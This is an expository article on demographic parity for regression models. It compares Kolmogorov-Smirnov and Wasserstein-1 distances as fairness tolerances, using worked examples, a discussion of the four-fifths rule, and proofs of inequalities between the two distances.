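# Demographic Parity for Regression as a Limit on Distributional Distance: Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein Versions

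## Demographic parity for numerical predictions, and two ways to measure a gap

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is a fairness requirement for predictive models. A model satisfies it when its predictions are statistically independent of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age, so that knowing a person's group gives no information about their prediction. The requirement does not consider whether predictions are correct, and a perfectly accurate model violates it when true outcomes differ between groups.

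Most early work on demographic parity dealt with classification, in which a model predicts yes or no. Regression predicts a number, such as a salary, an exam grade, or the risk that a borrower defaults. Parity also applies to regression, but it is a much stricter requirement there, and developers often settle for an approximation. They choose a distance between the distributions of predictions for different groups and keep it below a limit. Two common choices, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the Wasserstein-1 distance, measure different things.

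### From one rate to a whole distribution

When a bank's model only approves or refuses loans, demographic parity depends on one number per group, the approval rate, which must be the same for every group. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also compared rates. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) cited it as requiring the selection rate of every race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate.

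Many organisations want a score rather than a decision. Agarwal and colleagues observe that practitioners often resist tools that recommend decisions, because such tools limit their autonomy, while a score leaves the decision to them. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) adds two situations in which there is no known cut-off at which to check a rate. In the first, one company computes a score that others use to make decisions, so the developer does not know the cut-off. This happened with COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice. In the second, a lender sets the price of a loan directly from the score, so there is no cut-off.

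Each cut-off turns a score into a different yes/no classifier. Two groups can have equal approval rates at a cut-off of 0.5 and very unequal ones at 0.7. Demographic parity for a numerical prediction therefore has to hold at every cut-off, which requires comparing the groups' whole score distributions.

From here on, we use a small example in which a model gives people scores between 0 and 1. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in group A and from 0 to 0.7 in group B. Each of these is a *group prediction distribution*, the distribution of the model's predictions within one group. There are two standard ways to write down such a distribution.

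A group's *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, gives the share F(z) of the group whose prediction is at most z. In group A, F_A(z) is 2z up to z = 0.5 and 1 above that. In group B, F_B(z) is z/0.7 up to z = 0.7 and 1 above that. If the bank approves everyone who scores above z, a group's approval rate is 1 − F(z), so the gap in approval rates equals the gap between the two CDFs at z.

The *quantile function* takes a rank and returns a score, the reverse of the CDF. Q(u) is the prediction at rank u within the group, where u = 0 is the bottom and u = 1 the top. Here Q_A(u) = 0.5u and Q_B(u) = 0.7u, so the person in the middle of group A scores 0.25 and the person in the middle of group B scores 0.35. Formally, Q(u) is the smallest z for which F(z) is at least u. This definition is needed because a CDF can jump or run flat. Where the CDF rises smoothly, the two functions are inverses,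 so F(z) = u exactly when Q(u) = z. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to move between two styles of fairness rule, "the same share of each group below this threshold" and "the same score at this rank". The second style also appears in regulation, as in European and British pay-transparency rules that call for median and quartile figures.

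The *density* at a point is the share of the group per unit of score near that point, so it measures how tightly predictions crowd together. Group A's predictions are spread over an interval of length 0.5, which gives a density of 2, and group B has a density of 1/0.7, about 1.43. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, assumes throughout that densities never exceed some constant C. An interval of width h then holds at most a share C × h of any group. In the example, C = 2 is enough.

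An *atom* is a single prediction value that a positive fraction of a group shares. It rules out any such ceiling, because every interval around the atom, however narrow, contains at least that fraction of the group. At an atom, the CDF jumps and the quantile function has a flat stretch. Atoms are common because a decision tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same prediction, and models that round their scores create atoms too. Some methods remove them. For example, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, break the ties by adding a random amount, on the order of 0.00001, to each prediction.

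A model satisfies demographic parity exactly if F_A(z) = F_B(z) for every z. Statistical independence concerns every set of scores, not only sets of the form "at most z", but checking the CDFs suffices because the CDF of a real-valued prediction determines its whole distribution. Any yes/no rule that applies a common cut-off to the score therefore also satisfies parity. Equality of the quantile functions is an equivalent condition. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, write parity both ways, as a largest CDF gap of zero and as an average quantile gap of zero. When these gaps are allowed to be positive, each one measures a distance between the two groups' distributions.

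### Why equal averages are too weak

A simpler condition would require the groups to have the same average prediction. This is easy to check and explain, but it ignores how the predictions are spread. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and another's between 0 and 1, so both average 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, nobody in the first group gets a loan, while 30% of the second group do. With a cut-off of 0.3, everyone in the first group gets one, compared with 70% of the second. Which group is disadvantaged depends on the cut-off, even though the averages are equal.

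*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, by Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, calls equality of means "weak" parity and equality of distributions "strong" parity. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, it splits a model's total unfairness into two parts, the variation between the groups' mean predictions and the variation between their standard deviations, which measure how widely each group's predictions scatter. The first part can be zero even when the second is not. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) gives the same reason for measuring disparity with a distance between entire distributions.

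Conditions on the mean nevertheless came first in regression. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study fitting linear regression under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as gender. They constrained either the mean outcome or the mean of the model's errors. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists names since used for the idea, including "mean difference" and "discrimination score". Part of the idea's appeal is computational, since the best predictor under that paper's version has an explicit formula.

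Related work required zero correlation between the prediction and the group label. With two groups, this is equivalent to requiring equal mean predictions. If the groups are coded as 0 and 1, p is the share of people in group 1, and m0 and m1 are the mean predictions, then the covariance of prediction and label is p(1 − p)(m1 − m0), which is zero only when the means are equal. With three or more groups on a single numerical code, zero correlation can be even weaker than equal means, because differences between the means may cancel. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) still uses this approach, removing the linear association between the inputs and the sensitive attribute before fitting the model.

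If a model outputs only 0 or 1, its mean prediction is the approval rate, which determines the whole distribution. Equal means across groups are then equivalent to full demographic parity, which may be why a condition on means seemed natural to carry over to regression.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Full parity requires the groups' distributions to match at every score. Charpentier and colleagues call this typically too restrictive for regression, because it can force large distortions in parts of the distribution that nobody is worried about. The usual response is to let the distributions differ, as long as the distance between them does not exceed a *tolerance*, ε. Setting ε = 0 restores exact parity. The differences that a positive ε permits depend on which distance is used.

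The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, or KS distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs:

KS = sup over z of |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|

The supremum, "sup", is the largest value of the gap, or the value the gap approaches if a jump in one of the curves keeps the gap from reaching it. In the loan example, KS is the largest difference in approval rates that any cut-off can produce. It lies between 0 and 1 and has no units.

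The gap in the running example looks like this:

| Score z | Share of A at or below z | Share of B at or below z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

For cut-offs z up to 0.5, the gap is 2z − z/0.7 = 4z/7, which grows with z. Beyond 0.5, all of group A lies below the cut-off, so the gap is 1 − z/0.7, which shrinks. The gap is largest at z = 0.5, so KS = 2/7, or about 0.286.

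Zhao defines "ε-statistical parity" as a KS distance of at most ε between two groups. Published tolerances are not always comparable, because Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of the other group, and allow a separate tolerance for each. If A and B are equally large, the population's CDF lies halfway between theirs, so each group's distance from it is 1/7, half the distance between the groups. With a tolerance of 0.15, this model would meet Agarwal and colleagues' condition but not Zhao's.

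### The Wasserstein-1 distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, has two formulas. One is the area between the CDFs, and the other is the average gap between predictions at the same rank:

W1 = ∫ |F_A(z) − F_B(z)| dz

W1 = ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du, with u running from 0 to 1

It is not obvious that these agree, since one adds up differences in shares and the other adds up differences in scores. A small example makes the agreement clear. One group has three members with predictions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and another has three members with predictions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. When the members of each group are ranked by prediction, the lowest two differ by 0.2, the middle two by 0.3 and the highest two by 0.1, so the average difference is 0.2.

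The two groups' CDFs are staircases that rise by 1/3 for each person, with a double step at 0.5 in the second group. Dividing the region between them into horizontal bars gives one bar per rank, each 1/3 high, with lengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Their total area is 0.6/3 = 0.2, which is the rank-by-rank average. Dividing the same region into vertical strips gives the CDF formula. The gap between the CDFs is 1/3 from 0.1 to 0.2, 2/3 from 0.2 to 0.3, and 1/3 from 0.3 to 0.6, so the area is 1/30 + 2/30 + 3/30 = 0.2. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025), on a widely used Python library, explains the computation with a similar picture, in which each rectangle corresponds to moving some people from one score to another.

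The general proof needs only one more idea. Wu (2026) gives the full proof in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* and cites a 1974 paper by S. S. Vallender as a classical reference for such calculations. We pair every member of one group with a member of the other in any way, using shares of people if the groups differ in size. The distance between the two scores in a pair equals the length of the range of cut-offs that have one score at or below them and the other above.

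If 60% of one group and 43% of the other have predictions at or below a cut-off z, at least 17% of pairs must have one prediction on each side of z, however the groups are paired. In general, the share of pairs separated by z is at least |F_A(z) − F_B(z)|. Integrating over all cut-offs shows that the average distance within pairs is at least the area between the CDFs. Pairing by rank separates exactly this minimum share at every cut-off, so its average distance, which is given by the quantile formula, equals that area.

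The argument also shows that W1 is the smallest average distance that any pairing of the two groups can achieve. This is why W1 is also called the earth mover's distance, after the least work needed to reshape one pile of soil into another.

For the running example, W1 is quicker to compute with the quantile formula. The gap at rank u is 0.7u − 0.5u = 0.2u, which rises from 0 at the bottom to 0.2 at the top and averages 0.1, so W1 = 0.1 in the units of the score. The CDF formula gives the same value, since the gaps in the table form a triangle with base 0.7 and height 2/7, whose area is 0.1.

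That is also the difference between the group means, 0.35 − 0.25. De Angelis and Gray (2021) prove in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* that W1 equals the gap in means whenever one group scores higher at every rank, as one does here. In general, W1 is at least as large as the gap in means, because differences of opposite sign cancel in a mean but not in an average of absolute values. The two groups that both averaged 0.5 have a mean gap of zero, a W1 of 0.2 and a KS distance of 0.4.

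W1 belongs to a family. The Wasserstein-p distance, Wp, makes the same rank-by-rank comparison but raises each gap to the power p before averaging, and then takes the p-th root:

Wp = (∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du)^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to the largest gaps. W2 is the root-mean-square gap, about 0.115 in the example. As p goes to infinity, the formula tends to W∞, the largest gap at any rank (ignoring sets of ranks with total length zero), which is 0.2 here. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, study limits of all three kinds and apply them to every pair of groups.

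### The question

KS and W1 are both zero exactly when a model satisfies exact parity. Otherwise, KS measures a height and W1 an area for the same pair of curves. Keeping one of these distances below a tolerance ε is not enough to determine how large the other can be. For example, putting the example's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 raises W1 from 0.1 to 10 but leaves the KS distance at 2/7.

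## What each distance counts as unfair

If a model outputs only 0 or 1, its KS and W1 distances are equal. The gap between the two groups' CDFs is constant from 0 to 1 and equals the difference in approval rates, so its height (KS) and its area (W1) are the same number. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, prove that Wasserstein measures of unfairness reduce to ordinary demographic parity in this case. When predictions take more than two values, the two distances can differ, and the choice between them depends on how people use the predictions.

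### A limit that holds at every cut-off

Limiting the KS distance to ε ensures that no cut-off chosen later can produce a gap in pass rates larger than ε.

This guarantee is useful because cut-offs change. In credit scoring, they change with loan capacity, risk appetite and regulation, according to *findr* (2026). Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, add the example of colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, report in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* that financial institutions assess a score's fairness before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

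A KS limit also covers some rules that are not simple cut-offs. Suppose a lender approves each applicant with a probability that rises with the score. This has the same effect on approval rates as drawing a cut-off at random and applying it to everyone, so the gap in approval rates is an average of gaps that are each at most ε, and is itself at most ε. The limit is looser for rules that apply to a band of scores. If the lender sends everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 to manual review, the share under review can differ between groups by up to 2ε, because the band has two cut-offs.

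The KS distance does not depend on how many cut-offs have a large gap. It would still be 2/7 in the running example if the groups differed only at cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51.

### An average over cut-offs, or an amount

W1 adds up the gaps at all cut-offs. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the expected gap in pass rates at a cut-off drawn uniformly at random. Becker and colleagues extend this to any bounded range by dividing W1 by the range's length, L. In the running example, W1 is 0.1, so the average gap is 10 percentage points, while the largest gap is 28.6 points.

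The average gap depends on the range of cut-offs we use. No one in the example scores above 0.7, so every cut-off between 0.7 and 1 rejects everyone in both groups and adds a gap of zero to the average. If the range ends at 0.7 instead, the average gap rises to 0.1/0.7, or 14.3 percentage points, although no prediction has changed.

Jiang and colleagues also relate W1 to the number of decisions that a correction would change. Suppose the correction gives each member of group A the score that group B has at the same rank. A person's decision changes only if the cut-off lies between their old and new scores. If the cut-off is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the distance between the two scores. The average of these distances over the group is W1, so with a W1 of 0.1, the correction would change 10% of group A's decisions on average.

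Cut-offs matter less when the prediction is what people receive, such as a salary or the price of a loan. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that social studies often compare the median incomes of men and women, which compares amounts at one rank. W1 extends this comparison to every rank and averages the differences. If the scores in the running example are salaries in units of $100,000, group A earns between $0 and $50,000 and group B between $0 and $70,000. The average difference at equal rank is $10,000, whereas the KS distance does not give a dollar amount.

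An average can be small even when a few people lose a lot. In the example, the difference is $20,000 at the top rank and almost nothing at the bottom. An employer who wants to limit the difference at every rank needs to limit W∞ instead.

### Which groups the limit compares

Definitions of approximate parity also differ in which distributions they compare. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn's *Metrizing Fairness* defines approximate parity as Zhao does, by limiting the KS distance between two groups. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati's *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric* (2023) limits the square of a modified Wasserstein distance, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a distance of 0.1.

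| Work | Distance | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | KS | Each group with the whole population, with a separate tolerance per group |
| Zhao; Rychener and colleagues | KS | Two groups with each other |
| Ye and colleagues | KS or Wp | The pair of groups that differs most |
| Wang and colleagues | Wp | Every pair of groups, with one tolerance |
| Jiang and colleagues | W1 | The sum over pairs of groups |
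| Han and colleagues | W1 | The average over pairs of groups |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Squared, modified W2 | Two groups with each other |

With two groups, there is an exact conversion between the population form and the pairwise form. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population, so that p_A + p_B = 1. The population's CDF is the weighted average of the two group CDFs:

F(z) = p_A F_A(z) + p_B F_B(z)

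Subtracting this from F_A(z) gives

F_A(z) − F(z) = (1 − p_A) F_A(z) − p_B F_B(z) = p_B (F_A(z) − F_B(z))

Each group's gap from the population is therefore the pairwise gap times the other group's share of the population. This holds at every z, so it also holds for the largest gap, which is KS, and for the area, which is W1. It does not hold for W2. If everyone in group A has a prediction of 0, everyone in group B has a prediction of 1, and the groups are equally large, the W2 distance between the groups is 1. The W2 distance from group A to the population is the square root of 1/2, about 0.71, rather than the 0.5 this rule would give.

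The conversion affects large and small groups differently. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population in the running example. Its KS distance from the population is 0.1 × 2/7, or about 0.029, while group B's is 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.257. Group A's tolerance hardly matters here, because a group that makes up most of the population is never far from it. If the tolerances are 0.05 for group A and 0.3 for group B, the pairwise distance can reach 0.3/0.9, or 0.333. With a common tolerance ε, the pairwise distance can reach ε divided by the larger group's share, which is 1.11ε for a 90–10 split and 2ε for an even one.

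With three or more groups, comparing a group with the population can miss its differences from other groups entirely. If three equally large groups have pass rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, the middle group matches the population's rate of 50%, although it differs from each of the others by 30 percentage points. Only the other two groups' tolerances can limit this disparity. Averaging over pairs can also understate a disparity. If one group out of five is at distance d from the other four, which are identical, only four of the ten pairs differ, so the average is 0.4d, whereas a limit on every pair would apply to the full d.

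### Distances as families of utility functions

Rychener and colleagues offer a way to compare the distances on common ground. They consider distances of the form

D = sup over ψ in Ψ of |E[ψ(prediction) | A] − E[ψ(prediction) | B]|

where E is an average over the members of a group and Ψ is a chosen family of functions. They interpret each ψ as a utility function, which gives the benefit a person gets from receiving a particular prediction. Suppose you had to judge a model before birth, without knowing your group, your characteristics or your utility function. You might call the model ε-fair if, for every utility function you could turn out to have, the average utilities of the two groups differ by at most ε. This is the same condition as D ≤ ε.

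The KS distance comes from the family of step functions, which are constant except for one jump of size 1. They describe people for whom the only thing that matters is which side of a cut-off they fall on. W1 comes from the functions whose slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. For these people, one more unit of the prediction never changes utility by more than one unit. Integration by parts shows why this family gives an area:

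E[ψ | A] − E[ψ | B] = ∫ ψ′(z) (F_B(z) − F_A(z)) dz

The slope ψ′(z) can be anything between −1 and 1. The integral is largest when the slope is 1 wherever F_B exceeds F_A and −1 wherever F_A exceeds F_B. Its value is then the area between the CDFs.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is conceptually "no objective reason" to prefer the KS distance, and they favour other distances on computational grounds. Their conceptual argument shows that a utility interpretation is no reason to choose one distance over another, because every distance of this form has one.

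For a particular model, though, we have a reason to prefer one distance if we know how an organisation will use the predictions, because we then know which kinds of people are affected. W1's family leaves out the applicant who gets a loan at 0.50 and nothing at 0.49, because a step function has a jump, while the KS family leaves out the employee who values every extra dollar. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* similarly says that the choice of distance may depend on the problem setting.

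W1's family of utility functions also includes some strange preferences. In the earlier example, one group's scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other's from 0 to 1. The W1 distance between them is 0.2, which is the difference in average utility under the function |z − 0.5|. This function describes someone who wants a score far from the middle in either direction, which is hard to imagine for a salary. If we allow only people who never prefer a lower score, the slope must lie between 0 and 1, and the largest difference in average utility falls to 0.1.

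Miroshnikov and colleagues separate these cases by splitting W1 into two parts, one from the ranks where one group has the better prediction and one from the ranks where the other group does. Here each part is 0.1. In the running example, group B is ahead at every rank, so one part is 0.1 and the other is zero. An auditor can show whether a disparity consistently favours one group by reporting both parts, but not by reporting W1 or KS alone.

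### What happens when the score changes scale

Suppose a company replaces every score z with T(z), where T is strictly increasing, so everyone keeps their place in the ranking. A person's new score is at most T(z) exactly when their old score was at most z. Each new CDF therefore has the same value at T(z) as the old one had at z, and the KS distance does not change.

W1 depends on the units of the score, although adding a constant to every score does not change it. A tolerance for W1 therefore needs a unit, since a limit of 10 on salaries is strict in dollars and loose in thousands of dollars. Dividing W1 by the length of the score range removes the effect of units, but not of a nonlinear transformation. If we square the scores in the running example, they still lie between 0 and 1, and the quantile functions become 0.25u² and 0.49u². The average gap is then 0.24/3, so W1 falls from 0.1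 to 0.08, even though a lender who also squares the cut-off approves the same people as before.

Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a fault. Becker and colleagues think it is. A logistic regression can report either a probability or the linear score behind it, and both lead to the same decisions, but their W1 disparities differ. Becker and colleagues warn that a company could hide a disparity by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and compressing the parts where they differ. Han and colleagues also require a fairness metric to be invariant to such transformations.

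Miroshnikov and colleagues argue that a metric should respond to changes of scale and should approach zero as the groups' predictions approach each other. In their example, everyone in one group earns $50,000 and everyone in the other earns $50,001. W1 is $1, but the KS distance is 1, the same as if the difference were $50,000.

These positions don't conflict if we use different metrics for different kinds of prediction. A company cannot change what a dollar means by relabelling the scale, so a measure of pay inequality should reflect the difference between $1 and $50,000. The points on a credit score are a convention, so only the ranking matters if lenders adjust their cut-offs to the scale. A default probability is like a credit score when a lender uses it to rank applicants, and like pay when the lender uses it to set interest rates.

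When the scale of the scores is a convention, Becker and colleagues propose replacing each score with its rank in the whole population before computing W1. The result is the average gap in pass rates when the cut-off is a randomly chosen person's score, so cut-offs in crowded parts of the scale count for more. In the running example with equally large groups, it is 1/7, or about 0.143, and squaring the scores does not change it. As with KS, relabelling does not affect this measure, but it is the average gap over cut-offs instead of the largest gap.

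### W1 as the area between CDFs

W1 sometimes appears under another name. In 2023, Han and colleagues introduced a metric called "Area Between Cumulative density function Curves" (ABCC), which they identify as a Wasserstein distance. It is the integral of |F_A(z) − F_B(z)| from 0 to 1, which equals W1 for scores in that range, so requiring an ABCC of at most ε is the same as requiring a W1 of at most ε.

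Han and colleagues meant ABCC to replace two common measures, the gap in mean scores and the gap in pass rates at one cut-off. One of their experiments shows how the gap in mean scores can mislead. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared its scores by race. The gap in mean scores and the W1 distance were both 0.200. Adding a penalty on the gap in means reduced that gap to 0.008, but reduced W1 only to 0.108. The penalty had mostly made the differences between the groups cancel out in the average.

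ABCC does not satisfy the paper's invariance requirement, as the squared scores show. Han and colleagues prove invariance only for a companion metric, the area between the density curves. That area is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of each group whose scores fall in the same set. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists total variation with KS and Wasserstein as a measure of parity for whole distributions. Total variation is at least as large as KS because it also covers sets that no cut-off could produce, such as scores between 0.2 and 0.3 together with scores above 0.9.

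### Why a KS limit does not secure the four-fifths rule

Rychener and colleagues cite the US four-fifths rule as a way of enforcing approximate parity with a positive ε. However, the rule limits the ratio of two selection rates, while the KS version limits their difference. Suppose 5% of one group and 1% of another pass a cut-off. The difference is 0.04, which satisfies a KS tolerance of 0.05 at that cut-off, but the ratio is 0.2, far below the 0.8 that the rule requires.

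A KS limit of ε guarantees the four-fifths rule only at cut-offs where the higher of the two pass rates, r, is at least 5ε. The lower rate is at least r − ε, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is at least 1 − ε/r, which reaches 0.8 when r = 5ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, the guarantee covers cut-offs that at least 25% of the group with the higher pass rate passes, but not stricter ones. No positive tolerance works at every cut-off, because pass rates of ε and zero satisfy the limit and have a ratio of zero.

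In the running example, the gap in pass rates is smaller at a cut-off of 0.6 (0.143) than at 0.3 (0.171), but the ratio of group A's pass rate to group B's is further from equality at 0.6. At 0.3, 40% of group A and 57% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.7. At 0.6, nobody in group A passes, so the ratio is zero. A limit on differences protects people least when an employer hires only the top few percent of applicants.

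If the ratio of pass rates is at least 0.8 at every cut-off, the difference between them is never more than a fifth of the higher rate, so the KS distance is at most 0.2. But a limit on the KS distance does not guarantee that the four-fifths rule is met, and neither does a limit on W1, which averages the same differences. An organisation that has to meet the rule needs to check the ratio directly at the cut-offs it might use.

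### Legitimate differences and biased labels

The main objection to demographic parity, under either distance, is that it requires a model to ignore any real difference between groups in the outcome it predicts. Becker and colleagues write that parity is therefore "not an intuitive fairness measure in most cases". They call their measures "disparity measures" because even a large gap may have a justification that the score distributions do not show.

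Zhao proves a lower bound on the error of any model with exact parity. A group's average absolute error is the average distance between predictions and outcomes when we pair each person's prediction with their own outcome. W1 is the smallest average distance over all pairings, so the error is at least the W1 distance between the group's predictions and its outcomes. Under exact parity, both groups have the same prediction distribution, so by the triangle inequality their errors add up to at least the W1 distance between their outcome distributions. That distance is at least the difference in their mean outcomes. If two groups earn $50,000 and $40,000 on average, their average errors add up to at least $10,000. Zhao notes that most of this error can fall on a minority without much effect on overall accuracy.

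The usual reply is that the recorded outcomes may be biased. Rychener and colleagues distinguish the label in the data, such as a college grade average, from the ideal target, such as intellectual potential, for which no data exist. If the best prediction of the ideal target would have the same distribution in both groups, a parity constraint imposes a property that the ideal predictor has. The constraint can then make a model more accurate about the ideal target while making it less accurate about the recorded label. On this view, Zhao's result partly measures the accuracy on the recorded label that a model loses when it stops reproducing the bias.

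Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of true ability, but the records understate everyone in group B by 0.1. A model that predicts the records perfectly has no error about true ability in group A and an error of 0.1 in group B, so its mean squared error about true ability is 0.005. Among models with exact parity, the one closest to the records in squared error understates everyone by 0.05. This removes the difference between the groups but leaves an error in both, because parity doesn't depend on which group's records are right. The mean squared error about true ability falls to 0.0025, while the average absolute error stays at 0.05.

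The reply also depends on an assumption that nobody can check with the available data, since the ideal target is unobserved. Equal distributions may be plausible for an exam with biased marking, but not for the risk of a disease that is more common among older people, where parity across age groups would make the predictions worse. One compromise is *conditional demographic parity*, which compares only people who share some characteristic that counts as legitimate, such as occupation. In the experiments of *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, methods that aimed at plain parity did not always achieve the conditional version.

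Parity can also be too weak. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Nabi and Shpitser (2018), who show that it can miss a discriminatory causal effect. Suppose one group's qualification scores are distributed like the other's but 10 points higher, and a model deducts 10 points for belonging to that group. The two prediction distributions are then identical, so KS and W1 are both zero, even though each member of that group would have scored 10 points higher as a member of the other.

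## Proofs that each distance can bound the other

The KS distance is the greatest height of the region between the two CDFs, and W1 is the region's area. The region can be tall but very thin, so a developer who limits W1 may still be held responsible for a large gap in pass rates at some cut-off. It can also be low but very long, so one who limits the KS distance may be responsible for differences in amounts.

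One extra condition rules out each of these shapes. If one group's density never exceeds C, the region cannot be too thin, and

KS ≤ √(2 · C · W1)

If all predictions lie in a range of length L, the region cannot be too long, and

W1 ≤ L · KS

Rychener and colleagues describe W1 and KS as members of one family, the *Lp distances*, which integrate the p-th power of the gap between the CDFs and then take the p-th root. W1 is the case p = 1 and KS is the case p = ∞. (The Wp distances are a different family, because they take powers of the gap between the quantile functions.) The second inequality holds because the total gap, W1, is at most the maximum gap, KS, times the length of the interval. The first inequality bounds the maximum using the total, so it needs a limit on how quickly the gap can change.

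### From W1 to KS

Suppose group A's density never exceeds C, so that an interval of width h holds at most a share C · h of the group. We assume nothing about group B. Let k be the KS distance, and suppose that at some score z group A's CDF is the higher one by k:

F_A(z) − F_B(z) = k

Now move left from z by a distance t. Group A's CDF falls by at most C · t, because no more of the group than that can score in an interval of width t. Group B's CDF falls or stays level, which can only widen the gap. Therefore

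F_A(z − t) − F_B(z − t) ≥ k − C · t

The gap stays positive over a distance of at least k/C, and over that distance it lies on or above a straight line from k down to 0. The region between the CDFs thus contains a right triangle with height k and base k/C, so

W1 ≥ k²/(2C)

Rearranging this gives KS ≤ √(2 · C · W1). If group B's CDF is higher at z, we move right instead. Group B's CDF can then only rise, and group A's rises by at most C · t, so the same triangle appears to the right of z. When group B has an atom, the gap may approach k without reaching it. The argument then works for every value just below k, so the inequality also holds for k.

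Some pairs of groups meet this bound exactly. For example, suppose group A from the running example, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 with a density of 2, is compared with a second group that has the same scores, except that everyone who would have scored between 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.2. In group A, 40% score 0.2 or below, compared with 60% in the second group, so KS is 0.2. The affected 20% score 0.05 lower on average, so W1 is 0.01. The bound is √(2 × 2 × 0.01), which is also 0.2, so no smaller constant would work.

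The second group in this example has an atom at 0.2, which lets the gap close in a single jump. If both groups have a density of at most C, that cannot happen. Start again from F_A(z) − F_B(z) = k and move right. Group A's CDF can only rise, and group B's rises by at most C · t, so the gap is at least k − C · t on this side too. The region now contains a tent with two sloping sides, a height of k and a base of 2k/C. Its area is k²/C, which gives

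KS ≤ √(C · W1)

Two groups can meet this bound exactly, too. Let 20% of one group have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and 20% of the other have scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.2. The remaining 80% of each group have scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. Neither density exceeds 2. KS is 0.2, at a cut-off of 0.1, and W1 is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The bound is √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, which equals KS.

When the groups have different ceilings, C_A and C_B, the two sides of the tent have different slopes, and the same calculation gives

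W1 ≥ (k²/2) · (1/C_A + 1/C_B)

In the running example, C_A is 2, C_B is 1/0.7 and W1 is 0.1, so KS is at most √(0.2/1.2), or 0.408. The bound is 0.447 with a ceiling of 2 for both groups, and 0.632 with a ceiling of 2 for group A alone. The true KS is 0.286. All three bounds are loose because they allow for a worst case in which one group is absent from the scores where the other is densest. Here both groups have members at every score up to 0.5, so to the left of the peak the gap shrinks by 4/7 per unit of score, compared with 2 in the worst case.

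With more than two groups, the one-density bound applies to every pair as long as at most one group lacks a bounded density, since every pair then includes a group that has one.

### The source of Zhao's lemma

Zhao states a looser version of the one-density bound:

KS ≤ 2 · √(C · W1)

The paper calls this lemma "well-known" but gives no proof or reference. Results of this kind come from *Stein's method*, a set of probability techniques for measuring how far a distribution is from a standard one, such as the normal. Rosenberg (2007) states and proves the lemma in exactly Zhao's form in the lecture notes *Stein's method and applications*. Ross (2011) gives the sharper bound √(2 · C · W1) in the survey *Fundamentals of Stein's method*.

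Both proofs start from the families of functions behind the two distances, step functions for KS and functions of limited slope for W1. They replace a step that drops from 1 to 0 at z with a ramp that is 1 up to z, falls in a straight line to 0 at z + δ, and stays there. The ramp's slope is 1/δ, so its average differs between the groups by at most W1/δ. In group A, the ramp's average exceeds the step's only because of people who score between z and z + δ. They make up at most a share C · δ of the group, and Ross uses the fact that the ramp's height averages one half over that interval. This gives

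F_B(z) ≤ F_A(z) + W1/δ + C · δ/2

Widening the ramp reduces the first error and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at δ = √(2 · W1/C), where the two errors are equal and add up to √(2 · C · W1). The same argument with a ramp that ends at z covers the case where group A's CDF is higher.

Rosenberg counts everyone on the ramp in full, which makes the second error C · δ. The smallest total is then 2 · √(C · W1). This cruder count is why Zhao's constant is 2, although √2 would be enough.

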